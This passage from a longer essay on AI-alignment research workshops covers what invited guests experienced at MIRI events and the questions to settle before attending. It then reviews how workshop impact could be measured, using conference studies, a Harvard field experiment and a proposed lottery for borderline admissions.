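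That reading group suggests that sending guests a book or essay beforehand would help fill the most surprising gap in Arthur's visit, and would leave more time for their objections. Organisers who have thought about AI risk for years may forget that a guest has never heard the argument from the beginning. A retreat about the risk itself has to explain that argument, whereas a mathematician at a research workshop can work on a well-stated problem without accepting the reason for it.

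Vocabulary is a related problem. Arthur found that some guests could cite individual papers from memory while others had come out of curiosity, so conversations between sessions were often hard for newcomers to follow. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, told MIRI that differences in culture and communication might put researchers off more than the difficulty of its arguments (*01-21-2014 conversation between Jacob Steinhardt and Luke Muehlhauser on MIRI strategy*).

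Steinhardt preferred an introduction that started from something computer scientists already knew: people increasingly rely on autonomous systems, and badly engineered systems cause harm, so researchers need to learn how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar introduction, but it did not excite some people. Such an introduction is easier for an outsider to accept, but it may leave out MIRI's worry that a very capable system might pursue the wrong goal without any ordinary malfunction.

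None of the three guests reported leaving with a publication. Lim had a possible collaboration, Arthur had a blog post, and Baez had two. Baez was already an established professor, but a younger academic whose next job depends on papers may find it hard to justify a week of good conversation to a hiring committee. The time is easier to justify if the organisers plan a joint report or the guest can use the feedback in work already under way.

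Money was less of an obstacle, because the organisers paid for Arthur's travel and food. He had spent hundreds of euros of his own money travelling to job interviews in France. The Carnegie Mellon student says retreats of this kind usually cover all expenses. This may decide whether an academic without a travel grant can go, but it can also make them feel they owe their hosts a favourable opinion.

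### What people who were not invited missed

People who don't attend miss the corrections and introductions, even when the organisers later publish every talk. They may also have to guess what happened. The debate about withholding a result from MIRI's July 2013 workshop began when a reader asked, in *Recent MIRI workshop results?*, whether anyone had written anything up. One participant replied that the workshop had gone well and "some cool stuff happened", but would not say more because Yudkowsky wanted them to be more careful about making workshop results public.

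Readers then argued about what the silence meant. One said that academics routinely keep quiet about unpublished results. Another answered that the reason matters, since academics usually wait to improve a result, not because they think it may be dangerous. Nobody could settle this without seeing the mathematics. Even Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI and had been a few doors away from the workshop, did not yet know the result.

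Muehlhauser was much more open about strategy. Responding to the concern that MIRI overrated its results, he gave his median date for AGI, about 2065. This disturbed a reader who expected AGI around 2025 and was considering a donation. The reader asked what MIRI would do differently if the earlier date were right. Muehlhauser replied that if MIRI had believed this a year and a half before, it would have stopped several longer-term projects and spent its money on mathematicians. So an outsider who asked in public could learn a good deal about MIRI's plans but nothing about the theorem, which was more useful to a mathematician deciding whether to work on these problems.

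The Carnegie Mellon student saw the same difficulty from inside. One of the three main lessons in *Are we cooked?* is that safety is "very much localized and hidden from the rest of the world". The student thought that people who expect a catastrophe within three or four years should speak out publicly, and was surprised that many at the retreat agreed. Someone who knew the field only through its research papers would probably not have guessed that so many held this view.

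### Questions to settle before accepting

An invitee can avoid most of these problems by writing to the organiser before booking a flight.

- **Who pays?** Ask whether the organiser covers travel, lodging and meals, and whether guests must pay first and claim the money back. Ask who funds the meeting too, since a university may require staff to declare paid travel from a company or an advocacy group.
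- **Is anyone recruiting?** If so, ask which staff will give an opinion on candidates and whether they will take part in personal exercises. A candidate should also ask how likely an offer is and what would change the organiser's mind. Shlegeris had an answer to that before Arthur left home. Guests who do not want a job should say so early, which may let everyone speak more freely.
- **What should I read first?** Ask for one text that argues for the risk from the beginning and one that sets out the technical problem, with definitions of any unusual terms. Reading them also shows whether the subject is interesting enough to justify the trip. Then prepare a one-minute description of your own work and one question that people at the meeting could help answer.
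- **What may I use or cite?** Get the rule in writing, and ask about research papers and blog posts separately, because a rule written for journalists may not mention either. If you expect to discuss unpublished work of your own, ask what stops other guests from using it.
- **What happens afterwards?** Ask whether the organisers plan a report, a mailing list, another meeting or money for joint work, and who is responsible for it. If nothing is planned, keep the following week free to write to the people you met, while they still remember the conversation.

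## Measuring whether a workshop did any good

Organisers usually report how many people came, who spoke and how pleased the guests were. In *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, FAR.AI mentions "positive feedback from attendees" but does not say how many people responded or what they said. It also calls the meeting a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream. But ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and governments had held their first AI safety summit the month before, so the subject was gaining attention anyway.

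To know whether a workshop made a difference, an evaluator needs some estimate of what the guests would have done if they had stayed at home. High attendance shows that people wanted to come, and recordings show what the speakers said, but neither provides that estimate.

### Satisfied guests

Participants can be pleased with a workshop that changes little, as a trial in American medical research shows. In *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention*, Hawk, Murphy and colleagues (2023) selected 95 early-career researchers who had applied to a five-day residential workshop. They randomly assigned about half to attend, while the others continued their usual work.

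The workshops went well by the usual standards. Participants formed 12 new teams, and 86% of those who gave feedback on the last day expected the experience to help their work, though their ratings fell over the following year. Hawk and colleagues then counted the co-authors of participants and of people who did not attend, in the 18 months before and the 18 months after the event, excluding papers published within three months of it. Both groups' networks grew by about the same amount. Without the comparison group, the organisers could easily have credited the workshops with the participants' growth.

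Guests did report submitting more grant applications. However, that analysis counted anyone who didn't answer as having submitted none, and people who stayed at home were less likely to answer. Among people with complete answers, the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and its applicants were already so keen on collaboration that a workshop could hardly make them keener. Guests at alignment workshops may be similarly keen.

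Comparisons of this kind are rare in AI safety. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 fellowships, courses and similar programmes. None had published a comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The audit did not cover FAR.AI's workshops. Funders may know more than they publish. A commenter from MATS, one of the fellowships, said Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without sharing the results.

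### Asking the audience twice

Surveying people before and after an event at least measures change. In March 2026, Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, gave a public talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky about the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after.

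Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. They could match the before and after answers for 89 of about 180 people. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could jump 20 points when a few of them crossed a boundary. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

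Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs, and the rest did not raise it. An organiser could use a breakdown like this to see whose views a session is changing, though ten experts are too few to generalise from.

The event almost certainly caused the shift, because it lasted about an hour and little else could have changed people's answers in that time. But some people may have given the answer that seemed expected, and nobody knows whether the new estimates lasted a week. A move towards the speaker's view is also a benefit only if the speaker is right, and an equally persuasive sceptic might have moved the same newcomers the other way.

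A later survey can show whether a change lasts. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compared 135 people's answers from shortly before a CFAR workshop with their answers about a year after it. But over a year, people change jobs, make friends and read books whether or not they attend a workshop, so comparing them with their earlier selves cannot isolate the workshop's effect.

### Where MIRI's early guests went

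Careers matter more than survey answers, and MIRI's early guests have had over ten years to build theirs. Jan Leike, who attended in November 2013, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton came to the same workshop from Oxford and later worked at OpenAI and then ARC. Victoria Krakovna came from Harvard in June 2015 and later joined DeepMind to work on safety. Owain Evans, who attended that August, still speaks at alignment workshops.

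A fairer count starts with everyone who attended, because starting with the people who later became prominent can make any workshop look good. Yudkowsky had ten guests at the Oxford workshop in November 2013, and six of them appear on later rosters published by MIRI: Mihály Bárász, Benya Fallenstein, Hilton, Ramana Kumar, Leike and Gregory Wheeler. The other four, Stuart Armstrong, Catrin Campbell-Moore, Daniel Dewey and Bas Steunebrink, do not.

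However, whether people came back is a poor guide to whether they stayed in the field. Wheeler returned the next month and Campbell-Moore did not, but both made careers in academic philosophy. Armstrong and Dewey were already working on AI risk at Oxford and continued to do so.

The introductory workshops of 2015 give a larger sample, with 40 guests. At least nine of them appear on MIRI's rosters from 2016 to 2018, and three of those nine, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant, joined its staff. The other 31 include Evans, Hilton and Leike, who stayed in the field, and George Hotz, who later that year founded a company that makes driver-assistance systems.

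Even a complete record of all 40 careers would not show what the workshops achieved. Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, the year before she first attended, so MIRI cannot have introduced her to the subject. If organisers are good at spotting people who will work on alignment anyway, their guests will go on to impressive careers even if the workshop does nothing.

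Thomas-Walters raises the same concern about MATS, where 30% of former fellows who answered a survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might have found another way into the field. The field also doesn't gain a researcher if a former workshop guest takes a research job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have filled.

### A hurricane, a conference series and three evenings at Harvard

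Researchers in other sciences have found better ways to estimate what would have happened without a meeting. The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so anyone could see who would have been there.

Campos, Leon and McQuillin used this accident in *Lost in the Storm* to measure the collaborations that a meeting produces. They checked how often people on the programme later wrote papers together and compared this with the association's meetings from 2009 to 2011. They then subtracted the change over the same years at a similar political science conference, which took place as usual in April 2012. This method, difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both conferences. Their data covered 17,467 academics.

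Across all the meetings, 15.6% of participants later wrote a paper with someone on the programme, not counting co-authors of the paper they presented there. The cancellation lowered that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16% in relative terms, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.1 points. A simpler calculation gave a loss of 76 pairs of collaborators, out of nearly nine million possible pairs.

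The clearest loss was in collaborations between people at different institutions. Campos and colleagues found no clear change in how many papers people published overall. People may have found other co-authors instead, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The matches may have been worse, though, since papers by pairs who would have been at the cancelled meeting appeared in journals ranked five places lower, on average, than papers by pairs whose meeting went ahead.

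The Gordon Research Conferences are closer in format to an alignment workshop, with 80 to 150 people spending a week together. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) studied 1,254 attendees of 15 of these conferences in biology between 1992 and 1995. It matched each attendee with one or two researchers who had similar interests, experience and publication records but had not attended.

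Matching cannot remove every difference between attendees and non-attendees, because people looking for collaborators may be more likely to apply. Chai and Freeman therefore replaced actual attendance with a prediction based on how far someone lived from the venue, how long they had been publishing and how closely they resembled the typical attendee. By this estimate, going to a conference increased collaboration with other attendees by 9.4% for people who had never worked with any of them, and by 19.5% for people who had.

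Without the correction, attendance would have appeared to increase newcomers' collaborations 10.5 times. The two figures come from different statistical models, but a gap this large is a strong reason not to simply compare guests with people who stayed away. However, the correction assumes that distance, experience and similarity affect collaboration only by affecting who attends, and an experienced researcher at the centre of a field probably collaborates differently whether or not they attend.

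Random assignment avoids that assumption. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, reports an experiment run with Harvard Medical School in an $800,000 grant competition for medical imaging research. Anyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events in 2012. The organisers randomly assigned 402 participants to breakout rooms of about 30 to 40 people, where they spent 90 minutes discussing each other's ideas in front of posters.

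Of the pairs who had shared a room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of the pairs in different rooms. That is a 75% increase, although the plausible range runs from 4% to 112%. About 6,500 pairs shared a room, so the increase amounts to roughly eight extra pairs. The experiment cannot show whether those eight pairs did better research than they would have with other partners.

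### How far the results carry over

Each study suggests that meetings help people find collaborators, but alignment workshops differ from all three. The political science meeting had about 4,000 people on its programme, many of them strangers to each other. Alignment researchers who already share an office building may gain little from meeting again. The finding about different institutions suggests that a workshop helps most when it brings in people from other cities or fields. Junior Gordon attendees were also 64% more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with other attendees.

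Biologists in the early 1990s could not look each other up online as easily as researchers can now, so meeting in person was probably more valuable. At Harvard, everyone belonged to the same university system and had an immediate reason to find a partner, because each application needed at least two people. An alignment organiser could create a similar incentive by offering small grants to guests who start a project with someone they met at the workshop.

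The hurricane result can be used to estimate roughly what an alignment workshop spends for each additional guest who finds a co-author. Open Philanthropy granted FAR.AI $166,500 towards the New Orleans workshop, which had 149 participants, or about $1,100 per participant. If the workshop raised the share of guests who found a co-author there by 2.4 percentage points, it helped three or four people, at about $46,000 each. That is a lot of money for an introduction, but one important paper could be worth far more. The estimate also leaves out guests who learned something useful or changed what they worked on.

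None of the three studies measured whether attending a workshop changed what people work on, which may be the main purpose of a workshop for newcomers. A study of co-authors would not count a guest who went home and started an alignment project alone. It would also treat new papers by people who already worked on alignment as a success, even if they would have written equally good papers with someone else.

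*Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther and Na, 2021) analysed a randomised trial of a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors. Women who took part had three more co-authors and 1.6 more publications before tenure than they would otherwise have had. These results are much more encouraging than those of the medical trial. The economists' workshop gave career advice, while the medical one concentrated on writing a proposal in five days. The medical trial's 21-month follow-up may also have been too short.

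### A lottery for the last places

Organisers with more good applicants than places can run a similar trial. Suppose 600 people apply for 200 places. The organisers admit the 140 strongest applicants, reject the 340 weakest, and fill the last 60 places by lottery from the 120 borderline applicants who remain. Two years later, they compare how many of the lottery's winners and losers have published a paper on alignment.

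| Group | People | Published on alignment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted outright | 140 | 98 | 70% |
| Won the lottery | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Lost the lottery | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| Rejected outright | 340 | 34 | 10% |

Overall, 122 of the 200 people offered a place (61%) have published on alignment, compared with 52 of the 400 others (13%). Most of this 48-point gap comes from choosing people who were likely to publish anyway. The lottery groups, which were alike except by chance, differ by only 10 points.

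One workshop is too small to establish even the 10-point difference. With 60 people in each lottery group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the workshop could have had no effect or a large one. Six such workshops with the same results would bring each group to 360 people and narrow the interval to about 3 to 17 points. An organiser as active as FAR.AI could collect that much data in about three years if enough borderline people applied.

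The organisers should settle several details before they draw lots:

- **Papers.** Search public records for everyone in both groups, so the result does not depend on who answers a survey. Count people by whether they won a place, even if some winners did not come, because those who turn up may be the keenest.
- **Co-authors.** Count new co-authors among the 140 people admitted outright. Both lottery groups then have the same list of possible partners, but only the winners had the chance to meet them at the workshop.
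- **Choice of topic.** Write down what counts as alignment research. Ask two readers who do not know who won to classify each person's work before and after the workshop.
- **Other meetings.** Record whether the losers attended a similar workshop instead, since this would make the original one look less useful.

The result would apply to borderline applicants, not to the famous researchers whom organisers invite directly. It would still help an organiser who is deciding whether to add 60 places and needs to know what they would achieve. Applicants who miss out can watch the recordings at home, so the result would also show how much more people gain by attending.

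Organisers can also run an experiment without turning anyone away, by assigning guests to discussion groups at random, but this too would take many workshops. If 150 guests split into five groups of 30, 2,175 pairs share a group. At the Harvard rates, sharing a group would raise the expected number of joint projects among those pairs from about three and a half to six, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Joint projects may be more common in a small field, and organisers could also count follow-up meetings, which are more frequent than papers. Sharing a room does not guarantee a conversation. *Engineering serendipity* reports that the Harvard participants wore electronic badges that recorded their face-to-face interactions.

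In the discussion of Thomas-Walters's audit, a MATS representative objected to random admission. They argued that with perhaps only a few years left before AGI, admitting even slightly weaker fellows could be a significant loss. This is a good reason not to draw lots for every place, but a weaker reason not to draw them near the cutoff, where organisers can hardly tell applicants apart. Thomas-Walters cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

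If an organiser still refuses a lottery, Thomas-Walters suggests comparing people just above the cutoff with those who narrowly missed it. Many programmes already have the application scores this requires, but they need consent or another legal basis to use them. This comparison is less reliable than a lottery because the people just above the cutoff may still be slightly stronger.

Random admission can also put applicants off. More than half of the people who began an application for the medical workshops stopped at the consent form, which explained the random assignment. Hawk and colleagues suspected that the random assignment was one reason. Applicants may mind a lottery less if it decides only the last places and they know the alternative is an equally uncertain judgement.

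CFAR tried random admission in 2012, several years before it ran retreats with MIRI. It admitted 15 applicants to its early workshops and kept 17 others as a comparison group. A year later, attendees showed no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise, but the trial was too small to detect anything except a very large effect. CFAR did not write up the full results at the time because it thought they were not informative enough, and a staff member later called that a mistake. An organiser who admits people at random should announce a publication date before the workshop and keep to it whatever the result, since small trials become useful when others can combine them.
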